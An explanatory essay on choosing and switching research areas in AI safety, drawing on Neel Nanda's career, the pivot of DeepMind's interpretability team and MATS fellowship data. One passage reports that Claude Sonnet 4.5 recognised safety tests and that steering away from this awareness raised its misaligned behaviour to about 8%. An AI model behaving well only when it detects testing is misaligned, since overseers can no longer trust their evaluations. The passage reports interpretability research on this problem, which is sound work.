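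Both are mostly talking about when to leave a problem, and leaving an area takes more justification. Rogers-Smith advised people to consider switching if they were neither enjoying the work nor doing well "after a while", but didn't say how long that was. He was reluctant to name an early stopping point because people often enjoy work more as they get better at it, and some are miserable at first because they think they should already be good. He also suggested asking experienced people for an honest verdict and telling them how much it would help to switch sooner, so that they would find it easier to give a negative one.

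Ngo thought it was rare for someone to do well at work they don't enjoy, and suggested that such a person continue until even a string of successes fails to excite them. He thought one sign of an excellent fit was feeling confused or frustrated, after a good deal of experience, that everyone else keeps missing the point. People can feel this way because their own abilities seem normal to them. Some top researchers who read his draft told him they had never felt this, so its absence is little evidence of a poor fit.

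### Forming a view before or after joining a mentor

Newcomers get conflicting advice about whether to work out why an area matters before joining it. In a passage that Rogers-Smith reproduced, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that people enter an area, spend minutes or perhaps hours thinking about why others work on it, and then stay for years. He expected this to make much of their work orders of magnitude less useful than it could be. The New Zealand engineer likewise tells newcomers to first work out which issues they care about, because the skills they need depend on the problem.

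Ngo told people with little research experience to find the best mentor they could who was keen to supervise something relevant to alignment. The mentor could work in another field, as most of the best ones did. Newcomers could pick up many of the ideas behind alignment along the way. Nanda similarly wrote in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that he joined an interpretability team without being sure it was his best option, and that his views became clearer as he worked. The Timaeus researcher adds that newcomers are badly placed to judge between experts, who have answered the obvious objections dozens of times and can make almost any position sound convincing.

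Shah's argument holds even if experts are better than newcomers at judging which areas matter most. A newcomer who is told by an expert that robustness is the most valuable area, but doesn't know why, may well improve robustness in a way that does nothing for safety. Shah imagined that he might have a 1% chance of making valuable progress there, against 50% in an area he had thought through himself. Robustness would then have to be 50 times as valuable to justify choosing it. In the terms used earlier, understanding an area raises *r*.

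Shah made an exception for a newcomer whom the expert is willing to mentor. Carrying out the expert's research plan might then do more good than either option, because the expert can correct the newcomer's mistakes. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The worst choice is to take an expert's word for which area matters and work on it alone.

Newcomers with mentors may still never form their own view of AI risk. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* (2026) draws on one-to-one conversations with about 75 people on five fellowships, and gives the impression that a large fraction of fellows in the field could not explain from first principles why AI is dangerous. Fellowships last only 8–12 weeks, mentors usually want help with their own research, employers want to see a finished paper, and few fellows like to admit that they are confused. These impressions come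 mostly from talking to people who work on governance, and the essay is less sure that they apply to technical researchers. It also concedes that good intuitions often come from doing research, and that a fellowship with 30 deeply confused people and no papers would probably be worse.

How soon someone needs a view depends on how much control she has over her work. Rogers-Smith thought that engineers working on other people's projects could be useful without ever forming a detailed view, as long as they trusted their employer to choose well. Research leads need one, and future PhD students should have thought carefully about alignment by the time they choose a topic. Forming a view need not delay a first project. The introductory course he recommended took about five hours a week for eight weeks, and the 2026 post suggests spending about as long each week studying one senior researcher's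 arguments. The graduate could do either while working on a mentor's project.

Rogers-Smith worried that people would build skills for a couple of years and then fail to move to more valuable work, because it is easy to persuade yourself that your current work helps.

### Moves between neighbouring areas

A computer science PhD student who advises undergraduates has drawn a map of the field with four clusters of work. In the deep learning cluster, most people write code every day and experiment on neural networks. People in the conceptual cluster mostly develop ideas and arguments without coding. The other two clusters are governance, which works through policy and politics, and applications, which deals with problems that AI is causing now.

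| Cluster | Neighbouring clusters | Cluster across the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Conceptual, applications | Governance |
| Conceptual | Deep learning, governance | Applications |
| Governance | Conceptual, applications | Deep learning |
| Applications | Deep learning, governance | Conceptual |

The map's creator sees many connections in topics and skills along the sides and relatively few across the diagonals. If that is right, a researcher who moves to a neighbouring cluster should keep more of her specialist knowledge and skills, and find the move easier, than one who moves diagonally. Moves within a cluster should be easier still. Interpretability, evaluations and control all belong mainly to deep learning, so the graduate could move between them without retraining in a new discipline.

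The model of one trial can include this difference. With a one in five chance of tripling her output and a one-year trial, her horizon had to be longer than 3.5 years. If she loses *s* years of work in the new area while she relearns, the threshold becomes 3.5 + 1.5*s*. Losing three months raises it to about 3.9 years, and losing two years raises it to 6.5.

The map reflects one person's impression of the field and shows moves in both directions as equal. 80,000 Hours thinks technical researchers may be able to move into governance, a diagonal move on the map, because technical training is often useful there and most people in the field lack it. A policy specialist would usually have to learn to program before doing deep learning research. Someone torn between the two might do better to start with technical work.

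Research areas also change after newcomers choose them. In 2022, Rogers-Smith's examples of theoretical work included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants by working with them. They also included research on "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts. A year later, Ngo said that newcomers overrated both. Ngo treated evaluations as a secondary area with few publications, but the later engineering guide lists evaluation skills among those most in demand. In 2025, Nanda warned that newcomers to interpretability often work on fads that the field has already left, and advised them to check whether more neglected areas, such as control, also appeal to them.

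The guides' lists of promising areas have become outdated much faster than their advice on how to choose. *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)* still refers readers to Rogers-Smith, and the later guides keep his emphasis on fit, practical work and mentors but put less weight on preparation. The Timaeus researcher thinks that spending three to six months only on building skills is usually inefficient, and that most people should start a project and learn the skills it requires.

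### Trying work outside research

All these tests assume that the newcomer wants to do research. In October 2025, a former technical researcher who had become co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub argued that more aspiring researchers should try something else, such as managing research, making grants or running training programmes. Fellowships receive thousands of applications for a few research places, while organisations struggle to find managers who understand research. The co-director had almost turned the job down and had planned to return to research after a year, but found that they preferred running organisations. They judged the move at least ten times as good as the alternative.

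This is one success story from someone who now hires for such work. A reader asked for figures on how competitive these jobs are and suggested they might be just as hard to get, because people without technical backgrounds can apply too. The co-director also accepted that research may be the better choice for someone who has a strong record in it or expects AI to automate research soon.

The older guides support part of the argument. Rogers-Smith thought that excellent work in governance or a support role was probably better than mediocre technical research. If the graduate is curious about such work, she could organise a reading group or a weekend workshop to see whether it suits her before giving up a research place.

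## Neel Nanda: a year of trial internships, a specialism and a change of direction

Neel Nanda tells newcomers to work in sprints of one or two weeks, but his own trial of AI safety lasted a year. He now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that works from a model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Researchers can read all these numbers but mostly don't know what they mean.

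### Finance, a master's or a year out

Nanda came across AI safety at about 14, through Harry Potter fan fiction that led him to effective altruism. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he found the arguments reasonable but did nothing about them for a very long time. He studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, graduating in 2020, and interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading. By the end of his degree, his two obvious options were to work in quantitative finance, which he had enjoyed, or to stay for a master's, the default for students who were doing well.

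Nanda took AI safety seriously by then but didn't know what working on it involved. In his account of how he formed his views, he recalled vaguely picturing some people proving theorems and others doing "safety stuff" at the big AI companies. He also believed he had to work out for himself, before graduating, whether the problem was real and which research direction was best. This made him so anxious he almost gave up on the field.

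Nanda's first steps took only a few hours. He had a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours and came away annoyed that they kept telling him to do AI safety. But the adviser put him in touch with established researchers, and he found them to be sensible people with respectable jobs, whose work made sense to him. Jess Whittlestone also learned a lot from conversations before committing years to anything.

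Then the pandemic made a master's less attractive. Jane Street had offered him a job, but he realised that he could spend a year on AI safety and go back to finance if it went badly. He would give up a year's finance salary and delay his start in that career, but he would give up almost no safety research, because he wouldn't have done any at Jane Street. The graduate with a place on an interpretability project, by contrast, would delay useful safety work by exploring.

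### Three internships

Nanda did three internships back to back. He worked on mathematical and theoretical safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, experiments on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and empirical interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

Fitting three trials into a year can make the year much more valuable. For a single year-long trial with a one in five chance of tripling output, the threshold was 3.5 years. With three independent four-month trials, each with the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, and the threshold falls to about two years. This assumes that four months is long enough to recognise a good fit.

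Nanda's year of internships went worse than his later career suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't massively enjoyed any of the three or taken to the research areas much, and the pandemic didn't help. One of the internships was in interpretability, which he soon specialised in. A person can evidently spend months in a research area without finding the kind of work in it that suits them.

Nanda did become convinced, more generally, that the risk was real, that there was useful work to do, and that he could do it, even if it wasn't the work he had tried. He asked the researchers he met how their work would make a difference. One of them, at OpenAI, admitted to having started without clear views and formed them gradually on the job. By the end of the year Nanda had several offers.

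### Committing while unsure

Nanda accepted an offer from Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the inner workings of neural networks, and became roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. He was still unsure that this was his best option, but he was excited about the work and expected he could leave within a few months without hard feelings.

Nanda argues for committing under this kind of doubt. If ten good safety researchers each believe in a different agenda and only one agenda is right, a newcomer who can't tell which should give each a 10% chance. But he will get much more done by picking one researcher at random and adopting that person's views completely than by trying to follow all ten.

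The argument depends on research output growing faster than the time spent on an agenda. If output is proportional to time, a newcomer who divides a year equally among the ten agendas does a tenth of a year's work on the right one, the same as he can expect from picking one at random. If output rises with the square of time, dividing the year yields only 1% of a full year's output on the right agenda, while picking one still yields 10% on average. Picking one is much riskier, though, since nine times in ten he contributes nothing.

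The work at Anthropic suited him better than any of his internships had. He learned most about his fit after he had committed, as someone following 80,000 Hours' upside strategy might. According to an 80,000 Hours career profile, he now thinks he made the right decision for the wrong reasons. He thinks he gave too little weight to Olah's mentoring and his own excitement. He also thinks he worried too much about whether he would want to do this work in the long term, given that switching turned out to be fairly easy.

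Nanda left after a few months to work independently, which meant giving up easy access to Olah's advice. It went very well, and he published a paper that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected for a spotlight. He thinks he was lucky and doesn't recommend independent work to everyone. In 2022 he joined DeepMind as a researcher. A few months later the team's lead stepped down, and Nanda gradually took over without knowing whether he would be good at it. He found that he enjoyed managing and supervising people, which many researchers do only grudgingly.

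His own moves show only that changing employer can be cheap. He stayed in mechanistic interpretability throughout, so he kept his specialist capital.

### The change of direction

When Nanda entered the field, Olah's work had shown that some neurons in image models detect curves, and that others respond to various pictures connected with one person. Nanda then studied a model that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He worked out from its parameters that it used an unexpected algorithm based on Fourier transforms and trigonometry. It seemed possible that researchers could eventually understand everything important in a model. He thought they might well fall short, but that the chance of getting very far made the attempt worthwhile.

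By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he had concluded that this ambition hadn't worked out. He said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding a model well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceptive, although he doubted any other method could guarantee this either. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

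Those two views can imply the same expected value. A 5% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 50% chance of 10 units both average 5. So a researcher can lose faith in an area's most ambitious aim and still have good reason to stay in the area. Nanda didn't want the field to shrink, and he still thought it had been right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go.

Much of his team's disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. The team spent most of 2024 on them. It first measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations with a given number of features, and found designs that did better. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for the technique to be useful. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To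 Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more about sparse autoencoders once it tried to use them. It had predicted that detectors built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods did better. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided to give them lower priority.

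The team learned little that was useful in the early months because a slightly better or worse reconstruction score was not enough to decide whether to stop. An individual can make the same mistake if she judges a trial by how many experiments she completes. The team now aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks. It then looks for a practical task that would test what it has found, and moves on if there isn't one.

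In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced the new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They cited slow progress, and also argued that newer models behaved in ways that were much more worth studying. Their main example came from Anthropic, whose safety tests had found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on one prompt about being tested and on a contrasting prompt, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had used one of the simplest methods available, and understood very little of what was going on inside the model.

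| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely | Solve problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well |
| Choice of problems | Those that might lead to full understanding | Those where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage |
| Measure of progress | Often technical scores, such as reconstruction error | Performance on practical tasks |
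| Tools | Much effort on sparse autoencoders | The simplest method first, with autoencoders kept for discovery |
| Skills | Working with model internals and testing explanations of behaviour | The same skills, applied to a wider range of safety problems |
| Colleagues | DeepMind's interpretability team | The same team |

The first four rows changed a good deal and the last two hardly at all, which made switching easier. Nanda didn't have to find a new employer, make new contacts or learn a new discipline, and his colleagues changed direction with him. A junior researcher who lost faith in her team's approach while everyone else kept theirs would probably have to leave, and would find switching much harder.

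### Whether the change was right

Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that researchers who focus on impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years will steer away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

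A longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability complained that the change had come too late. The critic thought the disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's excessive admiration for Olah. Learning from Olah was clearly good for Nanda, but a field in which many newcomers follow the same mentor may be slow to notice when that mentor is wrong. Nanda had warned of a similar problem in his earlier post. If he works on a topic because Alice believes in it, Bob may count them as two independent believers.

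The ambitious aim gained a new defence in October 2026. One reason for the team's pessimism was superposition, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of space. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the classic evidence for this. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda objects that this stretches the word "readable" too far. If Cammarata is right, the team may have scaled back its aim too early, although knowing what each neuron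 responds to doesn't yet explain how they all work together.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has shifted substantially over the past year from trying to fully understand models to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributes the shift more to new needs than to past disappointments. Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading it, and recent incidents of unwanted behaviour need investigating. The two teams know each other's work well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

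### What one career can show

80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda because he had done well, so his story is very weak evidence that a year of exploring causes success. Suppose 200 graduates take such a year, and each has a 4% chance of ending up leading a research team if exploring helps, but only a 2% chance if it makes no difference. A graduate picked at random would be twice as likely to lead a team if exploring helps. But if we look for a team leader to interview, we will almost certainly find one either way. The chance of at least one among the 200 is over 99.9% in the first case and about 98% in the second.

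Nanda attributes his success mostly to luck. Mechanistic interpretability was tiny and growing fast when he joined, and people who enter such a field early can soon be among its most experienced members without being unusually good. Anthropic's interpretability team grew from about four people to more than 25. Someone who copied his year of internships now would be joining a much larger field and would have less need to find out whether useful work exists, which was one of his main uncertainties. He said in 2025 that people who already share his concern about AI should just start.

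Accounts of Nanda's choices also differ. On his website, he writes that he decided finance wasn't for him, but elsewhere he describes it as a path he knew he would enjoy. The 80,000 Hours profile credits the internships with helping him picture a long-term career in safety research but omits that he didn't much enjoy them. People tend to tell a story more tidily once they know how it ends, and a reader who sees only the tidy version might give up on AI safety after three internships as disappointing as his.

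Nanda's case shows that a person can dislike several trials and still find work in the field that suits them very well, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

*How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a first-person account of a search with a different result. It opens at a role-playing convention in 2016, where the author plays a terminally ill 19-year-old hacker. A few hours earlier, a group of hackers made contact with a superintelligent AI, and they are now arguing about whether letting it out would be far too dangerous or keeping it in would be a missed opportunity. The character hasn't told them she is ill, and while they argue she asks the AI whether it can cure her. She has a lot to gain if the AI is safe, but very little evidence about whether it is. The author wrote the account to clear their own mind and edited it to help readers understand other people in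 similar situations.

Nanda came close to the same result because he felt he had to settle questions on which experts disagreed. He avoided it partly by deciding he didn't have to settle them first. Even after more than a year of full-time research, he described himself as still very confused. He thought some people may be bad at forming views on such questions, or find it too stressful, but like Rogers-Smith, he believed they could still be useful on other people's projects. But Nanda had a finance career to fall back on and three organisations willing to take him on while he was unsure. Someone just as able and confused, but without those options, could have to stop looking much sooner.

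In the model of one trial, a person who finds nothing better goes back to her best guess and loses only the time. For someone deciding whether to enter AI safety at all, that best guess may be a job in another field. If she goes back to it, she publishes no safety papers, leads no safety team, and nobody interviews her about her year of exploring. Even the researcher who left technical work to help run the Cambridge AI Safety Hub wrote about the move as a success. Measuring how often a year like Nanda's succeeds would require following everyone who started one, including those who went back to finance.

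## The MATS fellowship as a twelve-week trial

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months of full-time work. The pilot had five participants, and 631 people have taken part since late 2021, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS has application scores, mentors' ratings and survey answers for hundreds of people, whereas Nanda's story covers only one person's trials.

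### From application to extension

The next cohort will run for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027. MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month, cover housing, meals and travel, and provide up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Fellows can then apply for another 6–12 months of funded research, and more than 80% of those who apply get it. In 2026, MATS added a shorter, ten-week autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

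Applicants first choose one or more of seven tracks, such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity. Each track contains several streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. MATS asks everyone to write short answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research also take tests of research judgement and coding, and the coding test takes 3–5 hours. Those who get through apply to particular streams, whose mentors may interview them or set further tests. A matching process then combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

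Until 2026, the streams did most of the reviewing themselves. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS introduced a central review, in which a language model scored applications against set criteria and mostly the highest scorers went on to the mentors. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the mentors, the mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 (fewer than 6% of applicants) received offers.

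Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. They write a research plan halfway through and present their work at the end. The stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* show that fellows' freedom to choose a project varies a lot. Some mentors assign the project. In Anthropic's stream, mentors and fellows pitch projects, but fellows have only about a week to try them out before ranking their favourites and committing for the rest of the fellowship.

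### What fellows and mentors learn and give up

In the model of one trial, a twelve-week trial with a one in five chance of tripling output is worthwhile for anyone with more than about ten months of work ahead. But the graduate was considering both evaluations and theory, and a fellowship would normally let her try only one. If each has a one in ten chance of tripling her output, trying one of them is worthwhile only if she has more than about 17 months of work ahead.

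She gives up whatever she would have done instead. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars, as it then called fellows, what they would most likely have been doing that winter if the programme hadn't existed. The most common answers were:

| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
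| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

A fellow who would otherwise have worked at an ordinary technology company gave up pay and engineering experience but no safety research. For a fellow who already had a mentor, the program replaced one research project with another. One alum later said they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, and another said that leaving their PhD for a while to work on something unrelated had strained their relationship with their supervisor.

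Mentors give up research time. In the same winter, 95% of mentors said that taking another scholar would have slowed their own projects. In return they get help with their research and learn much more about someone by watching them work for three months than they would from an interview. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They generally trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's, more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

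But three months was often too short for them to tell whether a person could work well independently or only under close supervision. A fellow has the same difficulty judging herself. If her mentor chose the question, she learns whether she enjoys answering it and how well she does so, but much less about whether she could choose good questions herself.

### Where alumni work

MATS's figures for alumni careers look very good:

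| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, notice for summer 2026 | Alumni, from 446 fellows so far | About 80% work directly in AI safety or security |
| MATS, notice for winter 2027 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | 75% work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, survey in 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% were doing alignment research, with or without an employer |
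| MATS, survey in late 2025 | 123 alumni | Most worked at AI safety organisations |

The first two figures come from advertisements, with no account of how MATS traced people. In another notice for the summer 2026 programme, the 80% covers only alumni who finished before 2025. The later 75% includes another year of graduates, who have had less time to find jobs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that prospects have worsened.

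In the 2024 survey, 56 alumni, or 78% of respondents, said they were doing alignment research. The response rate was 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share of alumni doing such research was therefore between 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing it, and 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because someone who has left the field has less reason to fill in a survey about it. The category was also broad, since 29% of respondents were doing research independently and only 49% had a job or internship in the field.

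MATS warns that mostly engaged and successful alumni answered the late-2025 survey. Of the respondents, 32 said they had gained research or technical skill from the programme, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These are all career capital. The list of answers didn't include finding out whether the work suited them, so the survey doesn't measure the programme's information value.

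MATS has no control group because it picks the applicants it considers strongest, not a random sample of suitable ones. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told the podcast host Haimes that MATS looks for people it can move fastest into leading roles, rather than those who would gain most from the programme. Many of those it selects would probably have done well anyway. More than a third of the winter 2023–24 scholars expected that they would have been doing alignment research that winter even without MATS.

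For summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 people who were waitlisted instead of getting an offer. MATS could still make a rough comparison by following them for a few years alongside the fellows who only just got in.

### How well applications predict performance

If application scores predicted how well people would do, there would be less need for trials. MATS (2026) tested this on five cohorts. The analysis names no author, but MATS's staff or someone working for them must have produced it, because it uses internal applications and mentors' ratings and was meant to guide the design of the autumn 2026 selection. An AI system probably did some of the work, since the method notes cite a file called CLAUDE.md, a common name for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant.

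The analysis's commentary also sometimes contradicts its tables. For example, MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers who reached them, but its table shows they ranked 19% of the bottom tenth.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave them for skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. Together, all the application measures accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Each figure comes from a model fitted to only 55 to 67 fellows and tested on those same fellows, so the model would probably predict a new cohort's ratings less well.

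Results for the coding test were even weaker. It helped predict who got into the fellowship, but not how well they did there. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a better coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among those who became fellows, the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts.

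This doesn't prove that coding skill is useless. Fellows are a narrow group, because the selection process has already removed nearly everyone with a poor application. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and scores vary half as much among fellows. The correlation among fellows would be only about 0.28, and the share of variation in performance that the score explains would fall from 25% to 8%. A fellow with a poor coding score probably had some other strength that persuaded a mentor to accept them, which would weaken the correlation further.

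Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. A mentor who rates a fellow highly on one quality tends to do so on all four, which suggests that the ratings mostly capture a general impression. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the ratings with reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans and reports correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. If two assessments from the same fellowship agree this little, some of the variation that applications failed to predict may be noise. One mentor's verdict at the end of the trial could therefore mislead a fellow about how good she is.

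The best evidence that a trial reveals something different comes from Nanda's stream. He selects fellows through his own process, which includes a ten-hour task, approximately, then several weeks of training and a research sprint. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at 23 of his trainees who also went through the central review for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 5 of the 9 who passed that review (about 56%) and 8 of the 14 who failed it (about 57%). Most of those 8 were ranked through Nanda's own process. He evidently saw promise in people whose applications had scored poorly, although their performance ratings were not yet available.

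All these results compare people with one another. The graduate wants to know how her output in interpretability would compare with her output in theory, and she would need to try both to find out. The analysis comes closest to addressing this when it describes what mentors in different areas look for. Interpretability mentors tended to favour people with strong mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. With her mathematics degree and limited programming experience, she would probably find it easier to get into an interpretability stream, but that doesn't mean she would do her best work there.

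### When a trial is also a job reference

Kidd told Haimes that employers often ask MATS whom to hire, and that MATS can recommend only fellows who have given it good evidence. The research plan also affects who gets an extension. Fellows therefore have good reason to do well at every checkpoint, which makes it risky to try something unfamiliar.

Suppose the graduate thinks she has a 60% chance of earning a strong reference in interpretability and a 30% chance in theory. She would learn more by trying theory. But if she needs a job when the fellowship ends, she may choose interpretability for the better chance of a reference. The fellowship would then help her career, but she would learn little about whether another area would suit her better.

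The pressure starts with the application. Research skills make up half of the central score for empirical research, and MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* describes how the score discounts them for people with less relevant experience. They count in full if an applicant's experience relates directly to the streams she applies to, at 85% if it comes from an adjacent area, and at 60% if it comes from a distant one. An applicant with 3 points for research skills would lose 0.6 points from her total score by applying to streams in a distant area. Empirical applicants who reached the mentors scored, on average, only about 0.7 points higher than those the central review rejected.

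The discount is reasonable if MATS wants fellows to produce good research within three months, since people with relevant experience probably start faster. But it makes the programme hardest to get into for people who want to use it to explore.

How often fellows choose safe projects is harder to establish, but MATS's comparison of two early cohorts gives a hint. The number of scholars who saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field rose during the summer 2023 programme and fell during the following winter's. MATS suspected that the winter scholars had concentrated on a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish. If so, exploring during a fellowship can weaken a scholar's publication record.

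Some fellows may also hide their doubts from their mentors, who are best placed to help. MATS noticed that fellows could be reluctant to tell mentors about problems because mentors' opinions affected their chances of continuing. Each fellow can now talk to a research manager too, but research managers also work with the mentors.

Employers suggested four-week work trials designed only for hiring, which could assess four or five times as many people. But each person would have less time to recover from a bad start, and so even more reason to stick to what they know.

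### Areas without mentors

Newcomers can try only areas for which MATS has mentors. Kidd said that 275 people had applied to mentor in one summer programme and that MATS rejected about 80% of them. About 30 advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%, then chose from the rest using past ratings and its own view of which agendas deserved more support.

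Kidd still calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, although he turns away four mentors in five. He thought at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and he passed their names to other programmes. So the areas newcomers can try depend on MATS's choices as well as on the number of willing mentors. For example, about half of the presentations in winter 2023–24 were on interpretability, and MATS then decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and make more room for evaluations, oversight and control.

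Using advisers protects newcomers from some poor choices of area, but it leaves few or no places in areas that the advisers underrate or where nobody is established yet. MATS tries to counter this by supporting some unusual agendas, and fellows sometimes leave their mentors' areas. Jesse Hoogland, for example, joined a stream on deceptive AI, became interested in how models develop during training, and went on to lead Timaeus, which studies this.

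### Learning faster with a mentor

The main reply to these objections is that researchers learn more per month in a mentored trial than in a solitary one. Thomas Larsen, now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, estimated that MATS helped him learn alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He had been planning to study infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the mathematics, and he had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered.

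His estimate comes from a testimonial on MATS's own website, so it probably describes an unusually good experience. If it holds for the graduate, she would need 36 weeks alone to learn what she could learn in 12 with a mentor. The extra 24 weeks would raise the threshold from 17 months to just over four years for a one in ten chance of tripling her output. The advantage of having a mentor would matter most to someone who thinks her horizon is short.

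Fellows also learn from each other. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers had been a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, said MATS had let people see what everyone else was working on without committing to anything. Someone in an interpretability stream could therefore get a much better idea of what evaluations work is like, even if she never did any.

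However, the quality of mentoring varies. MATS found that the mentors who added less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. The median scholar in winter 2023–24 reported communicating with a mentor for two hours a week. The reply also applies only to people who get in. The other 94% of applicants have to find another programme, test their fit on their own or apply again.

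Applying again seems worthwhile. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the difference must come from who chooses to reapply, since people who came close the first time are more likely to try again. But the wait for a place can be longer than the trial itself. Applications for the January 2027 cohort closed on 6 September, so a successful applicant waits more than four months to start. She should use that time to begin a small project of her own.

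### Do fellows stay in the area they tried?

The published survey results don't link the area of a person's fellowship to the area they work in now. In 2024, MATS asked alumni what kind of work they did, with categories such as working on alignment or on AI capabilities. In late 2025, it recorded their type of employer. If 75% of alumni work in AI safety or security, any number of them could have changed areas since the fellowship.

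Fellows generally use extensions to continue their projects. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 scholars applied for one, and before the summer 2026 programme MATS reported that about 75% of fellows continue. Most fellows evidently don't dislike the work enough to leave after three months. But an extension provides another 6–12 months of pay, so some may stay mainly because they have no job yet.

Some alumni have stayed in technical research and others have left it. Joseph Bloom worked on interpretability with Nanda and now leads a team on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Larsen worked with two mentors on alignment and later founded an advocacy organisation. In the 2024 survey, one respondent was considering a move into governance and another planned to decide after their current project whether to leave technical research.

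One alumnus would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether that had been a good thing. Another found the experience slightly negative and left feeling out of place in the field, but wondered whether this was a useful realisation. If we judged MATS by who stayed in the field, we would count the first as a success and the second as a failure, though the second may have learned more about their fit.

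MATS could collect better data fairly easily. It knows each fellow's stream and tracks alumni publications, so it could check how many later papers are in the same area as the stream. It would also have to ask fellows who changed areas why they did. If a fellow left interpretability because she found work she does better, the trial succeeded, but if she left because no interpretability team had a vacancy, she may have given up the area that suited her best.

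## A study of hot streaks: exploring first, then focusing

MATS began in 2021, so even its earliest fellows are only a few years into their careers, whereas research on established scientists can cover decades. 80,000 Hours cites one such study to support trying several paths, though it warns that this is only one paper. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) compared what people worked on before and during the most successful stretch of their careers. On average, they had worked on an unusually wide range of things beforehand and then narrowed their focus.

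### What counts as a hot streak

A hot streak is a period in which someone's work is much more successful than usual. The study measured success by auction prices for artists, IMDb ratings for film directors, and citations within ten years for scientists.

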